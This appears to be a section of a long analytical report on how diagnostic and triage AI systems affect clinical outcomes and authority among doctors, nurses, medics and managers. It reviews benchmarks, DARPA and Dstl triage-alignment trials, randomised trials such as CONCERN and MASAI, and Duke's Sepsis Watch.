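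EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases in the published study. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The second comparison matters more for everyday decisions, since the difficult cases came from journals, which tend to publish unusual ones.

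But each of these cases has a known diagnosis and a file containing the clues. Emergency departments also see many people with nothing seriously wrong, and some who never get a clear diagnosis. The Gatekeeper can answer any question the file covers, whereas a real patient may be unconscious or get worse while the laboratory runs a test. The physicians worked alone, while a hospital doctor with a puzzling case would call a specialist. The study did not measure treatment or survival. In Henderson, the argument was about how much fluid to give a woman with failing kidneys, and a correct diagnosis of sepsis would not have settled it.

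A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to practice by using the records of real emergency patients. The researchers tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model's lead of 12 percentage points was much smaller than the 33-point lead in Microsoft's emergency cases, but the models, cases and scoring differed, so comparing the two doesn't show how much simulation overstates an AI's accuracy. Even with real records, the model relied on staff who had already examined the patient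 and recorded their findings.

Both studies put the AI's accuracy next to the doctors', which leaves open how well a doctor would do with the power to override it. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and a doctor reviews every answer. Let c be the share of the AI's wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. The proportion of patients who end up with the right answer is

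0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × c

When an AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor who can override it improves on its accuracy only if the share of its wrong answers the doctor corrects is more than four times the share of its right answers the doctor spoils. A doctor who spoils one right answer in 20 must correct more than one wrong answer in five. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19, and the same doctor would have to correct more than 95% of its errors. As an AI improves, the right to override it becomes harder to defend on average accuracy alone.

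Doctors who override selectively do better in this calculation. A doctor who steps in only after seeing something missing from the AI's information, such as a dialysis catheter, may have a very low s. The Ohio experiment gives reason to worry about c, since its participants went along with the prediction despite having evidence against it in front of them. Neither diagnostic study measured c or s. Microsoft's next study, planned with Beth Israel, won't measure them directly either. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently.

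### Tuning an AI to the medic

Triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties, often has no right answer, whereas diagnosis usually does. Experienced medics can therefore disagree about triage without any of them being wrong. For example, after a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas in 2017, a nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, and a small team had to prioritize them for hours.

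The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme on decisions of this kind called In the Moment. It tests whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's own description, in which DARPA calls for algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning decisions that no person supervises.

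To match an AI to a medic, the researchers first have to measure how the medic decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four attributes:

- *Merit focus* is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, for instance by treating a victim before the attacker.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
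- *Personal safety* is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- *Search or stay* is how far someone prefers to look for more casualties over treating the ones already found.

Participants' choices in written dilemmas give them a score on each attribute. These scores predicted what people did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. The attributes therefore seem to capture more than how people answer questionnaires.

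In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues showed how to tune a language model to such an attribute without retraining it. They wrote instructions that defined the attribute and described how a person high or low on it would behave. To make the model act like someone with a strong sense of fairness, for example, they ran each dilemma five times with "high fairness" instructions and five times with "low fairness" ones. Each answer counted as a vote for the chosen option under the high instructions and against it under the low ones. If the model chose to treat the sickest patient first in four "high" runs and one "low" run, that option scored 4 − 1 = 3.

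They tested the method on 62 triage dilemmas covering six attributes, some of them similar to the four in the later work. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, matched a "high" target 49% of the time and a "low" target 51% of the time before any tuning. With the instructions it reached 80% and 76%, and with the voting added, 83% and 86%. The full method worked poorly on another model, Falcon, whose match with "high" targets fell from 61% to 47% and with "low" targets rose only from 39% to 49%. These were small models from 2023, and McVay and colleagues report that tuning also works on others, including DeepSeek's. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels for each answer. The researchers wrote the dilemmas to make those labels obvious, and a real medic's priorities may be harder to identify.

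### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues then tested the tuned AI with people who might one day use it. They recruited 75 members of the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from up to 64. They measured each person's attributes and chose the available AI profiles that matched that person best and worst. Participants saw decisions made by the matched AI, the mismatched AI and an untuned baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

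Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. With all four attributes included, a one-unit rise in this alignment was associated with a trust rating 0.289 higher. The effect is statistically clear but modest. The correlation was 0.23, which means that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the differences in trust.

The pattern was stronger for delegation. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI to the baseline by 2.75, which would raise the chance of choosing it from 50% to 73% for someone otherwise evenly split. Overall, delegators chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices.

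Because medics were forced to choose between two machines, the 85% result shows which machine they preferred but not how many would give up the decision. A medic who rated their own judgement at 9 out of 10, the aligned AI at 5 and the baseline at 3 would pick the aligned AI every time, but would never willingly hand over a patient to it. To measure how many would, an experiment would have to let medics keep the decision themselves, and preferably also let them give it to a human colleague.

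The medics' comparison of the tuned and untuned AI may also have been unusually easy. McVay and colleagues found that the two AIs differed more in alignment than people's own scores varied, so the medics were choosing between machines that probably differed more than two colleagues would.

Smith and colleagues ran a related pilot for the same programme with 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants saw AI triage decisions that agreed or disagreed with their own. When the AI agreed with them, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Leaving out the explanation seemed to lower trust, but this could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped most when the person already agreed with the AI, so here too they did little to change participants' minds.

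People who trust an AI because it agrees with them will also trust it when they are both wrong. That may be acceptable for a true dilemma, but medics can't always tell a dilemma from a decision that has a right answer. An AI tuned to agree with medics is the opposite of the "antagonistic" AI in Athey and colleagues' model, which keeps workers alert by disagreeing with them. It would make medics more comfortable delegating but remove a reason to reconsider their decisions.

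A medic also has no right to pass certain preferences on to an AI. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An AI tuned to the preferences of someone who puts comrades ahead of a more badly wounded enemy would break that rule consistently and quickly. An army using such systems would need someone with the authority to decide which attributes an individual may set, and that person would in effect be writing triage policy.

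### The medic who was an AI

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's equipment and methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers first measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These included merit and affiliation, as in the American work, and also a patient's likely quality and length of life. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate to them. The medic was an AI tuned either to resemble the participant or to differ, which the researchers revealed only after the exercise. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results.

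Researchers who want to know whether shared priorities matter have good reason to hide the machine from participants, because opinions about AI in general can swamp reactions to particular decisions. Smith and colleagues review earlier research showing that these opinions can be strong and can favor either humans or machines. In one study, people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and war. In another, people delegated more readily to an AI than to a person because they thought a machine was less likely to pursue its own interests.

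For the same reason, participants who said yes in the British trials were agreeing to rely on someone they took for a fellow medic, not on an AI. A human medic has training and a rank, can explain a decision afterwards and can face discipline for a bad one. Participants who assumed all this may have been willing to delegate partly because somebody else would share the responsibility. With software in that role, the participant might be the only person to answer for the outcome. Experiments on blame deal with responsibility separately.

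To consent meaningfully to delegation, a medic would need to know that the delegate is software, which decisions it will make, how to take back control of them and who is accountable for the result. Even then, consent may matter little in an army, because a commander can order a unit to use a system. The medic's trust then affects how willingly they comply, but not whether the AI decides, and the wounded have no say whether the medic consents or is ordered to use it.

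Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics treat larger groups more quickly, with an experienced medic's decision-making principles guiding other practitioners. This differs from tuning an AI to each user. If a hundred medics rely on a system that copies one senior colleague, that colleague gains influence similar to that of a hospital protocol's author. The other medics may not share the priorities built into the AI, and the American results suggest that they would then trust it less.

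### Rank, discipline and workload

All these experiments study how one person responds to a machine. They can vary the quality of the advice while keeping the patient the same, which no hospital could do ethically, so they measure individual reliance well. But no participant faced discipline for refusing the advice or had a supervisor who had seen the same alert. Participants in Ohio each judged ten cases, with no other patients calling for help.

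Heavy workload probably makes reliance on AI worse, if Aghion and Tirole are right that overloaded people approve more of what reaches them. The effect of rank is harder to predict. A senior doctor may ignore an alert that a nurse has to obey, and a nurse may use the same alert to get a doctor to come sooner. Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied the delegation of moral decisions to AI and found that people's preferences about its involvement depend on their role in the decision. If that holds in hospitals, managers, doctors and nurses may each want a different division of authority, and averaging their answers would hide the disagreement.

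Researchers could reproduce part of this in a laboratory by giving a pair of nurses the same misleading alert, putting one in charge of the other, and letting only the junior nurse see the catheter. They could then count how often the junior nurse notices the problem and speaks up, and how often the senior nurse listens. Morey and colleagues' ratings cover only the first step, noticing the problem, which Adam Hart had already done when the argument in Henderson began.

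## Randomised trials in hospitals and emergency call centres

Randomised trials test AI among staff who care for real patients and work with colleagues who outrank them. Researchers assign the AI to some patients, calls or wards at random, so if patients in the AI group do better, the AI is the likely reason. Three such trials, and a related study from Kenya, gave staff different amounts of control over decisions. Dispatchers in Copenhagen could ignore an alert. Two American health systems showed doctors a score based on how worried nurses seemed to be. In Sweden, software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and in Kenya a language model checked clinicians' decisions while the patient was still in the clinic.

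### An alert that dispatchers could ignore

When someone's heart stops at home, the caller often doesn't know what is wrong, and the dispatcher has to work it out from what the caller describes. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) while the ambulance is coming. Copenhagen's emergency medical service handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Around 70% of its dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics.

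In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, so the technology is much older than today's speech and language models. A machine learning model analysed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a set threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The alert was conspicuous but did not block anything else on the screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore it, but those who accepted it were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

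The main analysis covers 654 flagged calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. A gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the alerts had no effect (p = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers gave CPR instructions about equally often (64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it).

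This is weaker evidence against the alerts than it may seem. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. With the alert, dispatchers missed 6.9%, which may be a real benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups, so anything they learned from the alerts could have helped them on calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike.

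### How often the alerts were right

The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it caught, was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Dispatchers recognised more than 77.5% in the trial itself because it included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It was 17.8% for the model and 55.8% for the dispatchers. A sensitive system can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alert if the condition is rare, and only about one call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model's figure comes from roughly these numbers:

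- It flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, or about 944 calls.
- It also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366.
- Its alerts were therefore right in 944 of 5,310 calls, which is 17.8%.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed in the alerted group. Acting on the hidden alerts as well would have brought the total to 54. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert in both groups would have required 1,519 additional full responses to a suspected cardiac arrest. That is 28 for each additional arrest recognised, or about three more full responses a day over the 16-month trial to recognise one more arrest every nine days.

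The 17.8% figure also overstates how often the alerts were right when obeying them would have changed the response. Dispatchers sent a full response anyway in nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, which leaves 1,519 where they did not. If none of the 54 missed arrests got a full response either, the alert was right in only 54 of the 1,573 calls where obeying it would have made a difference, or 3.4%. A dispatcher who had listened to the caller and did not suspect a cardiac arrest therefore had good reason to doubt an alert.

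Ignoring the alerts was sound judgement about each call, but it may still have been the wrong policy. A person in cardiac arrest will die without treatment, so a city with enough vehicles and physicians might accept 28 unnecessary responses to find one more cardiac arrest. Another city might have to divert those vehicles from people with strokes or serious injuries. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that obeying every alert would raise the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, but they did not measure whether other patients would wait longer or estimate how many of the 54 people would have survived.

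Each dispatcher had to make this trade-off alone, in the middle of a call. A dispatch centre could make it for all of them by requiring a full response to every alert, but this would move real authority from the dispatchers to whoever sets the model's threshold. It could also require an intermediate step that the trial's instructions did not include, such as asking the caller again whether the person is breathing normally.

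Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and wish they had given them more training. They also want the model to raise fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms seems more promising, because training people to obey an alert that is usually wrong would produce many more unnecessary responses. A centre that relied on the alerts would also need more dependable equipment, since the trial's servers were too small for the load and the model missed a quarter of all calls.

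### A score built from nurses' charting

Most early warning systems use measurements such as heart rate and blood tests to score patients' risk of suddenly getting worse. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) instead uses what nurses do when they are worried. A nurse who notices that a patient is paler or slightly confused may start checking on them more often, even if every measurement is still normal.

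*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) lists the traces that this extra attention leaves in the patient's record. The model uses how often nurses take and comment on vital signs, whether they give as-needed drugs or withhold a drug, how often they write notes, and what the notes contain. It also uses the time of each action. For example, an extra blood pressure check at 3 a.m. could raise a patient's score even if the reading is normal.

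The system shows the score as a green, yellow or red icon in the list of patients and updates it every hour. The designers set the thresholds so that about 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. They consider yellow arguably the most important colour because it marks patients who are at increased risk but not yet deteriorating. In tests on past records, CONCERN identified patients 42 hours earlier than a common score based on vital signs.

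CONCERN is meant to get information from nurses to the people who can act on it. Nurses already record their worries, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that others rarely view these entries. Doctors often cover several wards and have little time to read them. CONCERN shows the icon to every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the patient's team, and they can open it to see which factors raised the score.

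In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals to show the icon or not. The hospitals belonged to two health systems in the north-eastern United States, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays between 2020 and 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

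Patients on the units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death after adjustment for differences such as age and other illnesses. NEJM Journal Watch gives mortality as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, and the risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. Rossetti and colleagues report that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, but their average stays (6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 without it) and their adjusted ratio of 0.914 both imply a reduction of about 9%.

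A one-third reduction in deaths is very large for an icon that interrupts nobody, and the way the researchers counted deaths may exaggerate it. They recorded only the first serious event in each hospital stay. If doctors moved a patient to intensive care and the patient died there, they counted only the transfer. More transfers would therefore reduce recorded deaths even if nobody lived longer.

This can explain only part of the difference, though. At the rates seen without CONCERN, the 33,024 stays with CONCERN would have included about 314 recorded deaths and 447 transfers. They actually included 181 deaths and 505 transfers, or 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 of those patients later died, most of the reduction in deaths would remain.

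The researchers also excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. Earlier warnings may have prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner. If so, the trial would have excluded some dying patients from the CONCERN group and not counted their deaths. These problems make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they don't show that there was none.

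### Whether nurses gained a say

In *Columbia University Irving Medical Center's Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, described the system as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". If doctors act on those instincts more often, nurses gain real authority.

The trial measured deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, sepsis, transfers to intensive care and readmissions. It did not measure who first suggested a transfer, whether doctors came sooner when a nurse called, or whose opinion prevailed when the two disagreed. The researchers planned to interview staff mainly about whether they understood the tool, thought it technically competent and trusted it. Nurses' formal authority stayed the same because the hospitals kept their existing rules on calling for help in both groups.

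The increase in transfers is the best indirect evidence. Staff with the authority to move patients did so more often on the units with CONCERN, as one would expect if they were taking nurses' concerns more seriously. But a doctor could also have seen a yellow icon and ordered the transfer without talking to the nurse, in which case the nurse's observations would have influenced the decision without the nurse taking part in it.

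Older trials suggest that the effect of a warning depends on who receives it and what that person can do about it. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), patients whom the software flagged were nearly nine times as likely to die as other patients, so the alerts did identify patients at high risk. But notifying a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. A nurse who cannot order treatment still has to persuade someone who can, and the alert may not have made that easier.

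Sending the alert to people with more authority is not enough either. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested sending alerts straight to the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who are suddenly getting worse. About 18% of patients moved to intensive care whether or not the team received the alerts, but the trial had only 571 patients and could have missed a modest effect. According to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, the benefit may depend on the whole chain from detection to response, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

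CONCERN could even weaken a nurse's position. Suppose a nurse is worried about a patient but the icon is green, perhaps because the nurse has been too busy caring for the patient to chart. The nurse then has to argue against a score that is supposed to represent nurses' own judgement. A doctor who has learned to trust the icon may be harder to persuade than one who never had it.

CONCERN also gives a nurse who wants a doctor's attention a reason to record more, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's theory subordinates may withhold information from a boss who can overrule them. A nurse might learn to turn an icon yellow on purpose. This would give the nurse some influence, but if many nurses did it, the score would become less accurate and doctors would have reason to ignore it. Nursing directors can see the scores for a whole unit on a dashboard, so the charting that alerts doctors to a patient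 also gives managers a new view of nurses' work.

### How many radiologists see a scan

The AI in the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial had more control over the work than the alert or the icon did. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but in MASAI, software determined which scans got a second reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, lists breast screening as one of the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI assistance improves diagnosis.

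In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score while they read. For scans scoring 8 or more, they first read the image unaided and then turned on marks showing suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

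Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which screening does not detect but which are found before the next screening or within two years.

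| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. There were also 11 fewer interval cancers, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* therefore goes beyond the evidence. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

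The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

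### What the radiologists kept and lost

A radiologist always decided whether a woman came back for more tests. But the software removed the second radiologist from more than nine in ten scans, and individual radiologists had no say in the cut-off.

A radiologist reading alone could still send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists might do this more often because reading alone made them anxious. In the full trial, radiologists held consensus meetings for 3.8% of women screened with AI and 3.7% of those screened without it, so there is little sign that they tried to avoid deciding alone.

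Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read scans alone, from the single-reading list. This rule excluded only one of the 16 radiologists in the trial, but in a permanent programme it could exclude every newcomer. They would then read only the small share of scans that still get two readings, and would have far fewer ordinary scans to learn from.

The trial also recorded how often radiologists overrode the AI's strongest recommendation. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Among the first 80,000 participants, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

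Recalling the other 301 women as well would have increased false alarms in the AI group from 617 to as many as 918. Lång and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to have the final decision. That seems right, but to judge how well radiologists used this freedom, we would also need to know how many of the 301 women were later diagnosed with cancer. The full trial showed the same pattern, with radiologists recalling 38.9% of the women in this group.

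These radiologists did not simply do what the software suggested, although the researchers wanted it to influence them. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. They accepted automation bias in principle and tried to use it to patients' advantage, but warned that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much once studies had shown it to be safe.

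Reliance may already have grown during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers in the first analysis and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the system and perhaps trusting it more, since they saw many of its warnings confirmed when women came back for tests. Growing trust improved the results in this case, but it could also make radiologists slower to notice if a software update made the scores less accurate.

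Low-risk scans will probably be the next point of dispute. In the first analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 scans with scores from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A programme short of radiologists could save a lot of time by letting the software clear these scans alone. Lång and colleagues mention this option but say that using AI without a human reader raises unresolved legal and ethical questions. MASAI tested replacing the second reader, so it provides no direct evidence on replacing both.

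Screening programmes are using AI before its effect on mortality is known. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to use it in mammography screening. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*.

### A language model that checks clinicians' work

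In the Kenyan study, the AI commented after the clinician had made a decision. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where many patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda and OpenAI tested AI Consult, a language model tool that reviews the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red result. Clinicians must look at a red result before they continue, but they can keep their original decision.

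In July 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the AI tool than among those without it. The two organisations presented this as a quality improvement study, and its main results are ratings of decisions, not deaths or recoveries. The ratings may also overstate the benefit, because reviewers worked from the written record. If the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, they could look more accurate without having treated patients differently.

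The result fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI advice helps less expert workers most, although the study did not compare clinical officers with specialists. The study also differs from the Copenhagen trial in how strongly managers encouraged staff to use the AI. Penda actively encouraged its clinicians, and its report with OpenAI describes this as necessary for the results. Clinicians may have changed their decisions because of better advice, management pressure or both.

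A red result that a clinician must open is more demanding than an icon or an alert, because it makes the clinician reconsider a decision that seemed settled. It can also protect the patient without requiring a less experienced clinician to call a senior colleague. But the error rates don't show how often clinicians kept their original plan after a red result, or how often they were right to keep it.

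None of these studies set out to measure authority, so the evidence on it in the table is indirect.

| System | Who could override it | What changed for patients | What was measured about authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert | The dispatcher, by ignoring it | No significant change in recognition of cardiac arrests | Arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert: 22 of 318 |
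| CONCERN | Any nurse or doctor, by disregarding the icon | Fewer recorded deaths, shorter stays and more transfers to intensive care | Nothing direct; transfers rose under unchanged rules on calling for help |
| MASAI | A radiologist made every recall decision and could ask for a consensus meeting, but did not set the cut-off for a second reading | More cancers found; interval cancers no more than 20% higher | Share of women in the AI's highest-risk group whom radiologists recalled: 38.9% |
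| AI Consult at Penda Health | The clinician, after viewing a red result | Fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in physicians' ratings | Error rates, which do not show whose judgement prevailed |

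## Field studies: how AI changes dealings between nurses, doctors and managers

Trials can show whether patients fared better with an AI system, but researchers have to observe and interview staff at work to learn who listened to whom. Most such field studies cover one or two hospitals and have no comparison group, so they are more useful for explaining how authority shifts between people than for measuring how often it does.

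### Nurses who telephone doctors

The best-known example concerns Sepsis Watch, a warning system that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina switched on in its emergency department in November 2018. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction for two years. The research institute Data & Society published their report in 2020.

Duke had tried automated warnings before. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who developed and evaluated Sepsis Watch, describe an earlier pop-up that could appear more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The team therefore put a person between the software and the doctors, and the new system worked in four steps:

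1. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated how likely each emergency patient was to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. It used the patient's medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs.
2. An iPad app showed each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already met the criteria.
3. A rapid response nurse, working in another part of the hospital, watched the app. For every red or black card, the nurse telephoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient.
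4. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracked it on the app until it was complete and followed up with the emergency staff if necessary.

Attending physicians had no time to watch another screen, but rapid response nurses already spent their shifts looking out for patients in trouble. Following up on treatment mattered as much as the warning. Duke's clinicians believed that sepsis treatment usually failed because nobody followed it up, and the Medicare measure requires dozens of steps within six hours of detection. The nurses' new job therefore included checking whether doctors had completed the treatment steps.

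Under this arrangement, a nurse called the doctor who had seen a patient to suggest that the doctor might be missing something. The nurse had never seen the patient and often had never met the doctor. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that one nurse's first reaction was "Are you kidding me?" The hospital reversed the usual flow of advice but did not change formal authority, with a clear rule that the nurses could not diagnose or treat sepsis themselves.

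### The effort of being heard

At first, some doctors responded to the calls with indifference or suspicion, and many wanted to know why the software had flagged their patient. The software gave no reasons. The WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

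To make the calls acceptable, the nurses avoided ringing just before a shift change, discussed several patients in one call to reduce interruptions, and asked whether it was a good moment to talk. They read the patient's record beforehand so that they could discuss the case as clinicians and not just pass on a colour. Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse's usual script mentioned the patient's cough and the tests already under way, then asked the doctor, "Are you thinking sepsis?" This raised the alarm but left the diagnosis to the physician.

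Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*, the effort by which staff make a new system fit existing ranks, habits and relationships. It often goes unseen because, when it succeeds, the software seems to be working by itself. Sendak and colleagues admit that the designers had not planned for nurses to read the record before each call. By the time Sandhu described the procedure in 2020, this was an official step. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, a digest of a STAT story, mentions the toll of repair work on nurses' well-being.

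The software's frequent false alarms made the nurses' calls harder. At the cut-off for a red card, only about one flag in five was right, a rate close to that of the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. But a Duke nurse had to telephone a busy superior about a false alarm, while a Copenhagen dispatcher could ignore one without telling anyone.

One doctor also complained to Sandhu that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, a Sepsis Watch nurse called about an hour later. If that impression was right, the model was partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion, much as CONCERN detects nurses' worries, and the nurse was then reporting it back to the doctor as new information.

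### Did the nurses gain authority?

The nurses gained access to senior doctors and some influence over what those doctors paid attention to. They now had a recognised reason to ring an attending physician about a patient in the physician's own department, and to ring again if treatment stalled. They also learned to assess sepsis from records alone, and several enjoyed it. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients because it "allows me to step back and use my mind in a different way".

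The nurses also had some control over when to call. They were told to call about every high-risk patient, but those who felt they knew too little often waited for more information to appear in the record. This gave them a little real authority, since a later call could mean later antibiotics. It also exposed them to blame, because a nurse who had waited while a patient got worse would have had to explain the delay.

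The Duke nurses gained almost no authority over the diagnosis itself. If a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, one nurse told Sandhu, "I don't disagree with them." Another thought doctors would react badly to being urged to start antibiotics, because the emergency physicians didn't know the nurses or what they did. Adam Hart in Henderson could base his objection on a catheter he had seen, but the Duke nurses were looking at a screen, and the doctor had usually examined the patient. Their deference may therefore often have been good judgement. The interviews don't show how many patients turned out to have sepsis after a doctor dismissed a nurse's call.

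Hospital leaders probably gained more than the nurses did. They saw sepsis as a priority, while many emergency doctors were more concerned with the broken bones and psychiatric crises in front of them. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), based on fieldwork before the launch, found that statistics persuaded administrators and individual cases persuaded front-line clinicians. The telephone calls brought the leaders' priority into every shift. One physician described waiting for the Sepsis Watch staff to ring and imagining them upstairs "looking down on me". Emergency physicians complained that the system interfered with their professional discretion, according to *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of the Elish and Watkins report.

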